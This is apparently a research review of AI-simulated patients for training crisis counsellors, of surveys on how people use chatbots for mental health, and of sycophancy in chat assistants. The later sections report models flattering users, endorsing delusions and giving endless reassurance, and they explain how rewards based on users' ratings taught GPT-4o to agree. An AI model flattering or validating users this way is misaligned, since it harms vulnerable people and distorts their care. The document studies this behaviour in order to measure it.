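| Poor suggestions | −5.9 (−0.39) | −5.5 (−0.28) | 0.4 (0.02) |

The effect size makes results on different scales comparable by dividing a difference by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary:

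d = difference ÷ standard deviation

Among trainees who practised alone, the share of strongly empathic messages fell by 9.6 percentage points. The changes had a standard deviation of about 18.5 points, which gives an effect size (*d*) of −0.52. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The difference between the groups had a *d* of 0.72. If the changes follow a bell curve, the average trainee with feedback had a better change in empathy than about 76% of those without it.

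The empathy result is the strongest in the study. The gains in reflections and questions are less certain. Louie and colleagues report both as significant, with effects of 0.32 to 0.39 (their results table has 0.36 where the introduction has 0.39), but they made 21 comparisons, and about one of those would fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. Neither gain remains significant after the correction they describe for multiple comparisons. The two groups also didn't differ clearly on either skill, so the study can't show that feedback caused the gains.

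People who practised alone became more confident, but their empathy declined. Their ratings of their own listening, questioning and reflecting rose by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 7. A training coordinator relying on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that practice alone was working.

### What the simulation rewarded

Louie and colleagues suggest that trainees adapted to the patients' replies. The researchers had instructed the model to resist suggestions, so it responded to advice with doubt or refusal. Both groups gave poor advice less often by the end. But the simulated patients responded in much the same way to warm and cold messages. A trainee who wrote "it must hurt to miss their birthdays" got no more from the veteran than one who asked for the date of the court hearing. Without feedback, trainees had little reason to keep writing warm messages.

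They also point out that the last patient was less forthcoming about feelings, which may have led trainees to ask for information instead of showing empathy. This could explain part of the fall in the group that practised alone, but not the gap between the groups, because everyone met the three patients in the same order.

Trainees may plausibly have learned what the simulation rewarded, but the experiment didn't test this directly. Researchers could test it by giving half the trainees a simulated patient who opens up after an empathic message and the other half one who doesn't. If the explanation is right, trainees in the first group should maintain their empathy better, even without feedback.

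Most participants found the simulated patients authentic, with average ratings above 6 out of 7. But one who had worked with addiction noticed that the patient kept politely refusing every suggestion, whereas real people, in this participant's experience, eventually say an idea is good just to end the discussion. A trainee who has seen only open refusal may mistake that kind of agreement for sincere agreement.

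### Why models trained to be helpful make easy patients

The Stanford patients were stubborn because they had been explicitly instructed to be. Without such instructions, language models tend to have the opposite fault and play patients who cooperate too much, because developers have trained them to give clear, complete and agreeable answers. A real patient in a first session may be vague, change the subject or insist that everything is fine. If a trainee suggests that a patient's father was perhaps doing his best, a real patient might say "you don't know him" and look at the clock, while a simulated one may reply that she had never thought of it that way and already feels lighter.

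This is an alignment risk in a place where people may not expect one, since a trainee needs someone less obliging.

How developers write the role can make the problem worse. Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *PATIENTACT*, point out that many simulators put the patient's whole history in the model's instructions. The model may then mention a childhood rejection as readily as a bad night's sleep. Safety training may also limit how well a model can imitate the speech of someone severely depressed.

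*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) measured how far simulated patients with depression differ from human ones. The researchers tested seven language models in two simulation frameworks, Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh, which differ in how they describe the patient and control the replies. Roleplay-doh, an earlier method by Louie's team, was the basis of the patients in the Stanford experiment. Another model played the counsellor, and the researchers compared the results with 1,398 conversations between humans.

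Researchers sorted patients' messages by stage. In the "problem" stage, the patient is stuck and tells the same painful story without much reflection. In the "transition" stage, the patient begins to examine the story, and in the "change" stage, the patient sees it differently. Simulated patients had mostly moved on from the problem stage by about their third message, while more than 40% of human patients' messages were still in that stage at every point through the first 16 turns.

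The simulated patients also talked too much. Their messages averaged 64 to 319 words, depending on the system, compared with 18 for the humans. Nearly every simulated message expressed a clear emotion, while a third to a half of the human messages were neutral at any point in the conversation. A trainee working with such patients gets little practice at drawing out someone who answers "I don't know" or "fine, I guess".

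Larger models weren't reliably better at simulating patients. In both frameworks, OpenAI's open model with 20 billion parameters came closer to the human conversations than its version with 120 billion, and a Llama model with eight billion scored best overall. Hoang and colleagues suspect that more capable models produce patients who are too coherent and self-aware. The choice of framework generally mattered more than the choice of model. The researchers didn't test the strongest models now available, but a crisis line shouldn't assume that an upgrade will make its simulated callers more realistic.

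### How human were the human conversations?

The human conversations in the comparison were crowd-sourced or acted, which is an important weakness. Nearly two-thirds were online chats between crowd workers. Someone paid to discuss a problem for a few minutes may have no reason to move beyond describing it, so the 40% figure may not hold for real therapy. Online chat messages are also normally short, whereas a patient in a therapist's office may talk for several minutes at a time. Hoang and colleagues used these conversations because privacy rules make real sessions hard to obtain.

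Twenty mental health professionals also chose the more realistic of two simulated patients. Their majority choice matched the benchmark's ranking in 92% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

However, the pairs came from systems at least four places apart in a ranking of 14, which made the choice easier. The professionals also saw only the first three patient messages from each conversation. Their choices support the view that some simulated patients sound more human than others, but can't confirm what happens by the sixteenth turn. The professionals agreed only moderately with each other (kappa = 0.43).

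Hoang and colleagues studied research systems and conversations about depression, not ReflexAI's products or crisis calls. ReflexAI's simulated callers may be much better, since the company develops them with crisis line staff. A crisis centre could check by running a similar comparison with transcripts of its own calls, if it has permission to use them.

### Teaching simulated patients to hold back

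PatientAct, built by Sabour and colleagues, controls how much the simulated patient reveals. The software gives the patient a trust level between 1 and 4, starting at 2.5, and sets a minimum level for each item in her history. After every exchange, it estimates how the trainee's message affected her trust and raises or lowers the level by a quarter or half a point. If a memory of a parent's rejection requires a level of 3.5, for example, the patient will share it only after at least two very good exchanges or four slightly good ones. If the trainee asks too early, she may go quiet, change the subject or become defensive.

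People with a background in psychology rated 80 conversations from PatientAct and three earlier systems, without knowing which system had produced each one. On a five-point scale, PatientAct scored 4.15 for realism and 3.82 for the quality of its resistance. The best of the other systems scored 3.52 and 3.15. In PatientAct, how the counsellor treats the patient affects what she reveals, which addresses the flaw that Louie and colleagues suspected in their own simulated patients.

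In *Beyond Compliance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, ResistClient, to play clients who resist the counsellor. They had another model rewrite parts of 1,849 Chinese counselling conversations so that clients resisted when a real client might, such as after a careless question, and trained ResistClient on the results. In a second round of training, they used counsellors' ratings to reward it for working out a believable reason for the client's reaction before replying.

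In full sessions, ResistClient cooperated in 60.8% of its replies, compared with 87.9% for Patient-Ψ. Experts rated ResistClient's realism at 2.39 out of 3 and Patient-Ψ's at 1.87. But a lower cooperation rate isn't necessarily better, and the study includes no rate from real sessions for comparison. Another system, which simply keeps the client unreceptive, cooperated almost as rarely (62.3%) but scored only 2.01 for realism. The timing and variety of resistance seem to matter more than the amount.

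In a separate test, Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 how clients resist, and it resisted nearly as often as ResistClient. This suggests that instructions alone can achieve more than Liu and colleagues imply. GPT-5.1 mainly had difficulty with timing, since about 59% of its resistant replies came where the reference conversations also had resistance, compared with 70% for ResistClient, which had the advantage of training on the same collection. Only four counsellors took part in the expert work, and resistance that seems natural in China may not seem natural elsewhere.

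Neither team had trainees practise with its system. A more realistic patient should be better to learn from, but it could also discourage a beginner. Some of the Stanford participants blamed themselves when the patient kept rejecting their help.

### From simulated callers to real ones

In the Stanford experiment, "improvement" meant doing better with another simulated patient about 20 minutes later. Louie and colleagues didn't test whether the skills lasted or worked with real people, and they deliberately left suicidal thoughts out of the scenarios, which limits what a crisis line can conclude from the results. The experiment also had no group that practised with a human partner or didn't practise at all.

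The only figures from real crisis calls come from the vendor, ReflexAI. Its *Increased Practice Simulations and Feedback Results in Stronger 988 Counselor Performance* covers 41,993 conversations handled by 174 counsellors at Volunteers of America Western Washington, a large 988 centre. Fifty-one counsellors had completed at least eight simulations, all followed by immediate feedback, and 91 had completed fewer than four. Those with at least eight received the top overall rating in "17% more conversations" than those with fewer than four. The figure was 18% for assessing suicide risk and 16% for empathy.

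These results are encouraging because they concern real callers and the simulations included the feedback that seemed to matter at Stanford. But counsellors were not randomly assigned to do more or fewer simulations, so the heavy users may have been keener, newer to the job with fresher training, or already better at it. Counsellors who completed four to seven simulations did only 2% better than light users on suicide risk, compared with 18% for those who completed eight or more. Practice might help only after several attempts, but the same pattern would appear if the most committed counsellors did the most simulations.

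The size of the difference is also unclear. If light users earned the top rating in half their conversations, "17% more" could mean 58.5% or 67%. The almost 42,000 conversations came from only 174 people, so a few very good or very poor counsellors could affect the averages. ReflexAI supplied the training and feedback, and its own software also produced the ratings used to measure success.

A fairer test wouldn't be hard to design. A crisis centre that can't train everyone at once could choose at random who uses the simulations first, while the others spend the same number of hours in role-play with colleagues. Supervisors who don't know which training each counsellor had would then rate a sample of real calls and check, for example, whether the counsellor asked about suicide and about access to a gun or pills.

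Such a trial should pay particular attention to calls that go badly, since an easy simulated caller prepares trainees least for these. *Cornell researchers track how crisis counselors learn from difficult conversations* (2026) describes a method, developed with the support service Crisis Text Line, that uses software to examine how volunteers respond when a conversation starts to go badly. The method is meant to find counsellors who need more training and support, but it could also show whether simulated practice helps counsellors recover a conversation.

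### When software marks the counsellor

Crisis lines also use AI to assess counsellors after training. Lines for Life says that traditional call centres check about 3% of calls a month, while its own AI evaluates every call for qualities such as "depth of empathy" and open-ended questions. At 3%, a supervisor would check about two of the 60 calls a volunteer might take in a month, and would probably never discover from those that she rarely asks about suicide late at night. Software that evaluates all 60 calls could detect this.

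Counsellors may learn to say whatever the software scores highly. If it counts "that sounds really hard" as empathy, a volunteer can raise her score by saying it more often, even to a caller who has just asked her to stop. A long silence may be the kindest response to someone who is crying, but it doesn't appear in a transcript, so the software can't reward it.

The Stanford study had a milder form of this problem. The feedback model and the scoring software were both trained on the same annotated conversations, so trainees who copied the suggested wording were likely to score well, whether or not a patient would have felt better understood. Still, the software matched human labels for strong empathy 81% of the time, about as often as the three experts who annotated a tenth of the transcripts agreed with one another. It was weaker at recognising good reflections, and it scored each message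 separately instead of the whole conversation.

Some participants disagreed with the feedback for good reasons. The one with addiction experience thought the feedback focused on empathy when the children's safety should have come first, and said they would have called child protection. If the scoring software also put empathy first, a trainee could lose marks for making the right decision. Another participant, who had received criticism on six of seven messages, said, "It feels like nothing's ever going to be right for this AI."

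AI judges can also lead developers to choose the worse version of a simulated patient. When Sabour and colleagues removed the part of PatientAct that works out the patient's reaction before she replies, human raters rated the conversations worse on all five measures, while the AI judge rated them better on all five.

Such errors are more serious when the chats are graded. *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht, 2026) describes VirCo, a German teaching platform where some chats with a simulated client count as formal assessments. Students get feedback from the AI and can also ask a trainer or other students for it. They can also give the client's messages a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the developers use these ratings to improve the system. After a difficult chat, a student may mark down a client for being realistically uncooperative. If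 enough students do this, their ratings could make the clients more compliant, much as users' ratings helped make GPT-4o more flattering.

A crisis line that uses AI to score every call can still have supervisors review 3% of calls as a check on the software. Supervisors should choose those calls at random and rate them before seeing the AI's scores. They should also listen to some extra calls that got top scores, because a counsellor who has learned what raises the score can get a high one without counselling well. If supervisors often disagree with the AI's scores, the crisis line shouldn't use them to decide who is ready to take calls alone.

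## How many patients use general chat assistants, and for what

Many patients consult ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar assistant about their mental health, although no clinic has chosen or tested the tool for them. Survey estimates of how many American adults do this range from 10% to 54%, largely because researchers asked different groups different questions.

### Who answered, and what counted

The lowest figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), which reports that one in ten adults use chatbots for emotional support, based on a national survey in February 2026. A few days later, the health policy organisation KFF (2026) began a survey that found 16% had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health. KFF's question was broader, since someone who looks up the symptoms of bipolar disorder may not be seeking emotional support.

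Other researchers got much higher figures. Stade and colleagues, in *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, found that 24% of a sample of US adults, balanced by age, sex and race, used language models for mental health. Ueda (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, found that 35% used AI for mental health at least weekly, but surveyed only members of a commercial online panel aged 18 to 49. People who take paid online surveys are probably more likely than most to try new software.

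Rousmaniere, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* that 48.7% of their sample used language models for mental health support. Everyone in the sample had an ongoing mental health condition and had used a language model in the past year.

The research organisation RAND has run two national surveys of Americans aged 12 to 21. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reported that 13.1% had asked AI for advice when feeling low or anxious. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reported 19.2% in the second survey.

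*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, 2026) reports that 40% of 181 first-year psychology students in Belgium had used a chatbot for support. The study also recruited 276 users from the general public, but this sample can't be used to estimate how common use is because only users could take part.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
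| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Ever, for emotional support | 10% |
| McBain and colleagues, February–March 2025 | 1,058 Americans aged 12–21 | Ever, for advice when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | 1,343 US adults | Past year, for mental health information or advice | 16% |
| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21 | Ever, for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
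| Stade and colleagues | US adults | Any use for mental health | 24% |
| Ueda, October 2025 | 1,805 US panel members aged 18–49 | At least weekly | 35% |
| Bernaerts, October 2025–March 2026 | 181 Belgian psychology students | Any experience | 40% |
| Rousmaniere and colleagues, February 2025 | 499 US adults with a condition who already used language models | Past year, for psychological support | 48.7% |

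### How 10% and 49% can both be right

Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, cite Pew research showing that 49% of American adults have used a chatbot, or about 490 in every 1,000. If 100 of those 490 used one for emotional support, they would be 10% of all adults but about 20% of chatbot users.

Now suppose that 200 of the 1,000 have an ongoing mental health condition, and that they use chatbots as often as everyone else. Ninety-eight people would then qualify for Rousmaniere's survey. If 48 of them use a chatbot for support, the survey would report 49%. But those 48 are only 24% of people with a condition and less than 5% of all adults. The other 52 people who use a chatbot for support would come from the 392 chatbot users without a condition, or 13% of that group. The number with a condition is invented, but the example shows how one population can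 produce 10%, 20% and 49%.

Different denominators don't fully explain why the surveys' figures differ. Stade and colleagues divided by everyone they surveyed, as KFF did, but got a higher figure than KFF. They think their sample probably includes too many keen users of technology. Their cautious adjustment for this gives an estimate of 13 to 17 million American adults, or roughly 5 to 6%.

The highest estimate is hard to believe. OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports that 53.6% of 507 adults in a George Mason University survey used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. That was in December 2025, two months before Pew found that only 49% had used a chatbot for anything. Both figures can't be true of American adults unless the two surveys' respondents understood "chatbot" differently.

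Respondents sometimes misunderstand questions about using chatbots for mental health support. For *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, an online study from April 2024, Luo, Wang and colleagues invited people who had said they used ChatGPT for emotional or mental health needs. Of the 334 who completed the questionnaire, 64 failed a validity check, mostly because they had misunderstood what such support meant.

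### More young people, but not more regular users

RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the rise from 13.1% to 19.2% as growth of more than 40% in a year. The second paper dates the first survey to 2024, but the first paper gives its dates as February and March 2025, so the surveys were about nine months apart.

The share of all the young people who asked for advice at least monthly barely changed, from 8.6% in the first survey to 8.2% in the second. Among users, it fell from 65.5% to 42.8%. The growth in use therefore came from people who ask less than once a month.

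Some of it may reflect changes to the survey. The second questionnaire added "stressed" to the list of feelings, and many teenagers would admit to stress more readily than sadness. The second sample also had fewer children aged 12 to 14, who use chatbots for this the least.

### Why chat logs give smaller shares

AI companies can count conversations directly. Bernaerts cites OpenAI's analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations between May 2024 and July 2025, in which 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection. Anthropic analyzed a million conversations with its assistant Claude in March and April 2026 and found that users sought personal guidance in about 6% of them. An eighth of those, or 0.7% of all conversations, were about relationships.

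These shares are much smaller than those in the surveys, but they are shares of conversations rather than of people. Suppose 100 people each have 50 conversations a month with an assistant, and 20 of them each talk about their mental health in five of those conversations. A survey would find that 20% of users seek support, while the logs would show that 2% of conversations (100 of 5,000) were about mental health.

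Estimates also depend on how conversations are classified. A woman who asks for help with a message to her estranged sister may be seeking emotional support, but a company might file the conversation under writing. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. Only 0.21% involved a real person explicitly asking for help with a psychological problem, while 4.90%, 23 times as many, mentioned mental health at all.

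When people checked a sample of the conversations, about a third of those the model had labelled as mental health were about something else. Logs don't rely on users' memory, but they cover one product at a time and can't show whether the user has a diagnosis or a therapist.

### What people ask for

Self-diagnosis and general information are among the most common uses. In KFF's survey, 11% of all adults had used AI to look up symptoms or read about a mental health condition, and the same share had asked for advice or coping skills. The survey also found that 10% had used AI to compare treatments, 9% to talk through personal concerns as they might with a companion, and 7% to help decide whether to seek professional care.

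Rousmaniere's participants most often wanted help with anxiety (73%), personal advice (63%) and help with depression (60%). One participant asked the model to act as a therapist trained in dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage strong emotions, and to draw on Buddhism.

Some people use an assistant alongside treatment. Stade and colleagues list supplementing existing therapy among users' aims, and a Belgian participant wrote that AI "offers me support between therapy sessions". Others use one to prepare for appointments or go over them afterwards. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), based on a Gallup survey, reports that 59% of recent users of AI for health did so partly because they like to do research before seeing a doctor, and 56% because they like to do it afterwards. These figures cover all health questions, and only 24% of recent users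 had asked about mental health or emotional concerns.

Patients also ask assistants to explain their records. In KFF's survey, 41% of people who had used AI for health said they had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. KFF doesn't report psychiatric notes separately, but a patient who can open her therapist's note on the evening of her session can easily paste it into ChatGPT and ask what "guarded" means. The wording she asks about may itself have come from a language model, if an ambient scribe drafted the note.

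Fewer people use chatbots for company. Pew found that 4% of adults use them for companionship, according to The Next Web (2026). Among the Belgian users from the general public, 14% used them to feel less lonely or have company, while 82% talked about personal concerns.

### Cost, availability and less fear of judgement

Seventy per cent of the Belgian users from the general public chose chat assistants partly because they are always available, and 38% partly because talking to a chatbot is easier than talking to a person. One of Rousmaniere's participants had used a model to get through the night after a death in the family, when they could reach nobody else.

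In KFF's survey, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. Uninsured people are younger on average, which probably explains part of the difference. Among everyone who used AI for health, 19% said a major reason was being unable to afford a provider, and 36% said a major reason was feeling more comfortable looking things up privately.

Most users are satisfied. In RAND's second survey, 92% of young users found the advice helpful, but only 25% found it very helpful. Among Rousmaniere's users, 63% said that language models had improved their mental health, and 9% had received a harmful or inappropriate response. These figures don't measure whether symptoms improved. McBain and colleagues also warn that users may rate an assistant highly because it flatters them.

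People are more doubtful about chatbots for others than for themselves. Among the Belgian students, 53% found their own conversations helpful, but only 18% would recommend chatbots for mental health. Their field of study may partly explain this. But in Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 36% of adults thought that chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for support with depression, and only 17% thought they do more to help.

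### What 77% of psychologists means

In the American Psychological Association's April 2026 survey of 1,242 psychologists, 77% had patients who discussed using AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. The association reports that 39% had talked with patients who used AI to diagnose themselves, 35% had patients who treated it as an additional mental health professional, and 33% had patients who used it to help with their treatment.

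It would be a mistake to conclude that 39% of patients diagnose themselves with AI. A psychologist counts towards the 39% if one patient has done it or if twenty have. If each psychologist sees *n* patients, and a share *p* of all patients mention some use of AI, then:

share of psychologists with at least one such patient = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each psychologist had 30 patients and 5% of patients mentioned AI, 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, of psychologists would hear about it from at least one patient, close to the survey's 77%. For self-diagnosis, about one patient in 60 mentioning it would be enough to produce the 39% figure. These aren't estimates of the real shares, because caseloads vary. If AI users are concentrated among the patients of psychologists who treat young people, a larger share of patients would have to mention AI to produce the same 77%.

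Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 36% reported patients becoming dependent on one, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The association's press release omits this restriction and gives the figure as 36% of psychologists. In the same group, 68% said these patients felt supported or validated, and 41% had patients who used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. One psychologist could report all three, about the same patient or different ones.

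### Patients who tell nobody

Psychologists can report only the chatbot use that patients tell them about. In RAND's second survey, 63.3% of young people who asked chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody about it, 28% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor.

Young people who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months were more likely to use chatbots for advice, but those who used them did not seem more likely to have told anyone about it. The survey included only 54 such users, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

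In the Belgian study, 64% of the 111 adults from the general public who were in psychological treatment had not told their therapist or counsellor about their conversations with chatbots. If only 36% of patients who use AI tell their psychologist, and 5% of a psychologist's patients have mentioned it, about 14% are using it. People who volunteer for a study of chatbots may be more or less open than other patients, so the real ratio of use to disclosure could be quite different.

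Even accurate advice can interfere with treatment. Suppose a therapist is treating a man for panic attacks by having him ride the bus until the fear passes, without seeking reassurance. On the bus he asks ChatGPT whether a racing heart is dangerous, and it correctly tells him that in a healthy person it usually isn't. When he reports that the rides are going well, the therapist believes he has learned to tolerate the fear, though he may still be relying on reassurance from his phone.

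McBain and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask patients about their AI use. A *JAMA Psychiatry* article, summarised in the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026), makes the same case in its title, *Patients Use AI—Clinicians Should Ask How*. Asking how patients use AI is more useful than asking whether they do. A patient who answers yes to "Do you use ChatGPT?" may use it only for recipes, whereas asking "What did you last ask it about your anxiety, and what did you do then?" would have uncovered the bus rides. Some patients will still prefer not to say, since privacy is part of the appeal for many users.

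When patients and clinicians don't discuss AI use, clinicians can also miss that a patient is drifting away from care. In KFF's survey, 42% of people who had used AI for mental health later followed up with a mental health professional, while 58% of those who had used it for physical health later saw a provider. Many of those who didn't follow up may not have needed an appointment. Among the 511 people in Ueda's sample who used AI for support and had ever seen a professional, 28% said their visits had become less frequent since they started using it. Some would have finished therapy anyway, so AI may not be the cause.

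Patients with suicidal thoughts, whose chatbot use clinicians most need to know about, may be among the heaviest users. Ueda classed 5.5% of respondents as heavy users, such as those who turned to AI for mental health every day. People who had thought about suicide in the past year had 2.4 times the odds of being in that group. Clinicians who ask these patients whom they talk to on a bad night should ask about chatbots as well as friends and family.

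## Sycophancy when patients or clinicians ask for advice

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please. The updated model flattered people, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company later wrote that one of its biggest lessons was that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

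### What changed in training, and what the tests missed

The update combined several changes, including the new reward for thumbs-up ratings and better use of memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tried it separately.

Changing the mix of rewards can teach a model to agree with users instead of correcting them, even if nobody at the company decided that it should. Suppose the main reward signal scores an honest correction one point above an agreeable answer, while users' ratings favour the agreeable answer by two points. If the main signal counts for 80% and the ratings for 20%, the correction scores 0.4 points higher overall (0.8 − 0.4). At 60% and 40%, the agreeable answer scores 0.2 points higher (0.8 − 0.6), so the model learns to agree.

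Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted its automated tests and the trial users' approval and launched the update. It now calls that the wrong decision. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly looked for harm by malicious users, a category that would not have included a lonely person asking whether to stop taking her tablets.

OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the older version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block launches over behaviour problems. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default model and reported that it gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o.

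OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later change to deal with warning signs spread over several conversations. ChatGPT can use "safety summaries", which are short notes on earlier worrying messages, for a limited time. In the company's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the latest updates improved safe responses by 50%. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether that means a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, for example. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it may do little for a patient with a delusion or a constant need for reassurance.

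### From a user's approval to a model's agreement

Suppose a man with panic attacks asks a model whether he should skip his sister's wedding. The model could tell him that staying home is a healthy boundary, or it could suggest going for an hour and agreeing on a way to leave. It gives the first answer, and he feels relieved and gives it a thumbs-up. Training on such ratings then makes similar answers more likely for other people with similar questions. The rating records only his immediate reaction, and a month later he may be more afraid of crowds than before.

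In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer sycophantic answers and how those answers affect them. In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each described a real conflict from their lives in an eight-turn chat. Half talked to a model the researchers had made sycophantic, and half to one they had made less agreeable.

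On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher. The sycophantic model also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain why people became more convinced they were right.

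Every group in the experiment discussed the conflict with a model, so part of the difference could come from the other model persuading people to apologise. The experiment also measured intentions rather than actual apologies, and the researchers chose low-stakes conflicts. Still, the participants were ordinary adults, and the effect remained after the researchers accounted for personality and attitudes to AI. It was stronger in people with a positive attitude to AI. Two companion experiments with 1,605 people used written scenarios and found larger effects. In those experiments, people's judgements did not depend on whether the advice sounded warm or machine-like, or on whether they believed it came from a human or an AI.

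The same paper measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorse what users have done. In one test, the models replied to posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users "49% more often" than humans, appears to be an average of differences in percentage points across three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47). It is easy to misread as a relative increase. If it is an average of point differences, the models endorsed the user's action in about 87% of replies that took a position on ordinary requests for advice, compared with 39% for human advisers. A relative increase of 48% would put the models at only 58%.

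### Avoidance, delusions and reassurance

A model does little harm by agreeing with someone who is right, and its agreement can help people who are too hard on themselves. Agreement is more dangerous when a mistaken belief, or the relief of acting on it, keeps an illness going.

Sycophancy can encourage avoidance. A man who stays away from a wedding, for example, feels better at once but never finds out whether he could have coped. If his family would have pressed him to go, an assistant that approves of his staying home reduces that pressure.

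A patient with a delusion is already convinced of it and may have stopped talking to people who disagree. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism, which they call provisional, in which a person's vulnerability and heavy chatbot use interact with the model's sycophancy and its tendency to invent facts. For example, a chatbot might agree that a neighbour is watching the patient, then supply a plausible but false explanation of how the neighbour does it.

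Reassurance is hard to recognise as a problem because the answers may be true. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted, frightening thoughts and feel driven to perform rituals that relieve the fear, such as checking a lock or asking someone whether everything is all right. The best-supported psychological treatment is exposure and response prevention, in which patients face what they fear without performing the ritual. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) explains that patients learn from the difference between what they predict and what happens. Reassurance can remove that difference too early for them to learn from it.

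Suppose a patient fears that he knocks down cyclists without noticing. His exercise is to drive home over a bumpy road and neither turn back nor ask anyone about it. When he gets home, he thinks there is an 80% chance that the police will come by morning. In simplified form, the lesson he could learn is:

surprise = predicted chance of disaster − what happened (0 if no disaster came)

If he waits, he will learn in the morning that his estimate was 80 points too high. Instead, he describes the bump to ChatGPT at ten past six, and it tells him that he almost certainly hit a pothole. His estimate falls to 15%, which leaves only 15 points of surprise when morning comes, and he may credit his safety to having asked.

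Fifteen minutes later he wonders whether it could have been a child, who would be lighter than a cyclist, and ChatGPT answers that too. By midnight he has asked 14 times, and each answer has addressed his latest doubt. His wife might have stopped answering after the third question or gone to bed.

All 14 answers could be accurate, so a test that counts false agreement would give the assistant a perfect score. A more useful assistant might answer once, point out that he keeps returning to the same question, and ask what he and his therapist had agreed he would do when the urge came. The repetition is hard to notice if he opens a new chat each time and the assistant has no record of the others. He could add the treatment plan to the assistant's standing instructions while he is calm, but he could also delete it when the urge returns.

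Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether reassurance from a chatbot weakens exposure treatment. Their concern comes from research on families, where symptoms often worsen when relatives keep answering a patient's questions. They also expect a model that hedges to do less harm than one that sounds certain. But if a patient fears hitting a cyclist, a hedged answer that lists unlikely ways to hit one could give him new things to worry about.

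### Replaying conversations that had gone wrong

Replies to delusional or suicidal users are easier to test than reassurance, because a bad reply can often be recognized from its text alone. An early test, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), ran eight models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, through 16 simulated scenarios. The models offered a safety intervention in only 37% of the turns where one was appropriate.

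*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead. Eighteen people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots gave the researchers their transcripts, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers selected 589 stretches of up to about 20 messages in which the chatbot had behaved badly or, for some measures, protectively. They gave each tested model the conversation up to and including one of the user's messages, collected its reply, then repeated this for the user's next message. GPT-5.1 scored the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings for the user.

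| Who wrote the reply | Showed delusion-linked behaviour | Facilitated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning version | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | Under 1% |

The original replies are a poor baseline because the researchers chose those conversations for the chatbot's behaviour. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, its rate of delusion-linked behaviour was 50%, down from 86% in the original replies. The drop from 50% with GPT-4o to 16% with GPT-5.4 is therefore better evidence of progress than the drop from 86% to 16%.

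Newer or larger models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship-building behaviours, such as romantic affinity, in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A low sycophancy rate didn't guarantee safe replies either. A small Qwen model had the lowest rate, at 9.9%, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the replies checked for this. GPT-5.4 did so in 63.2%.

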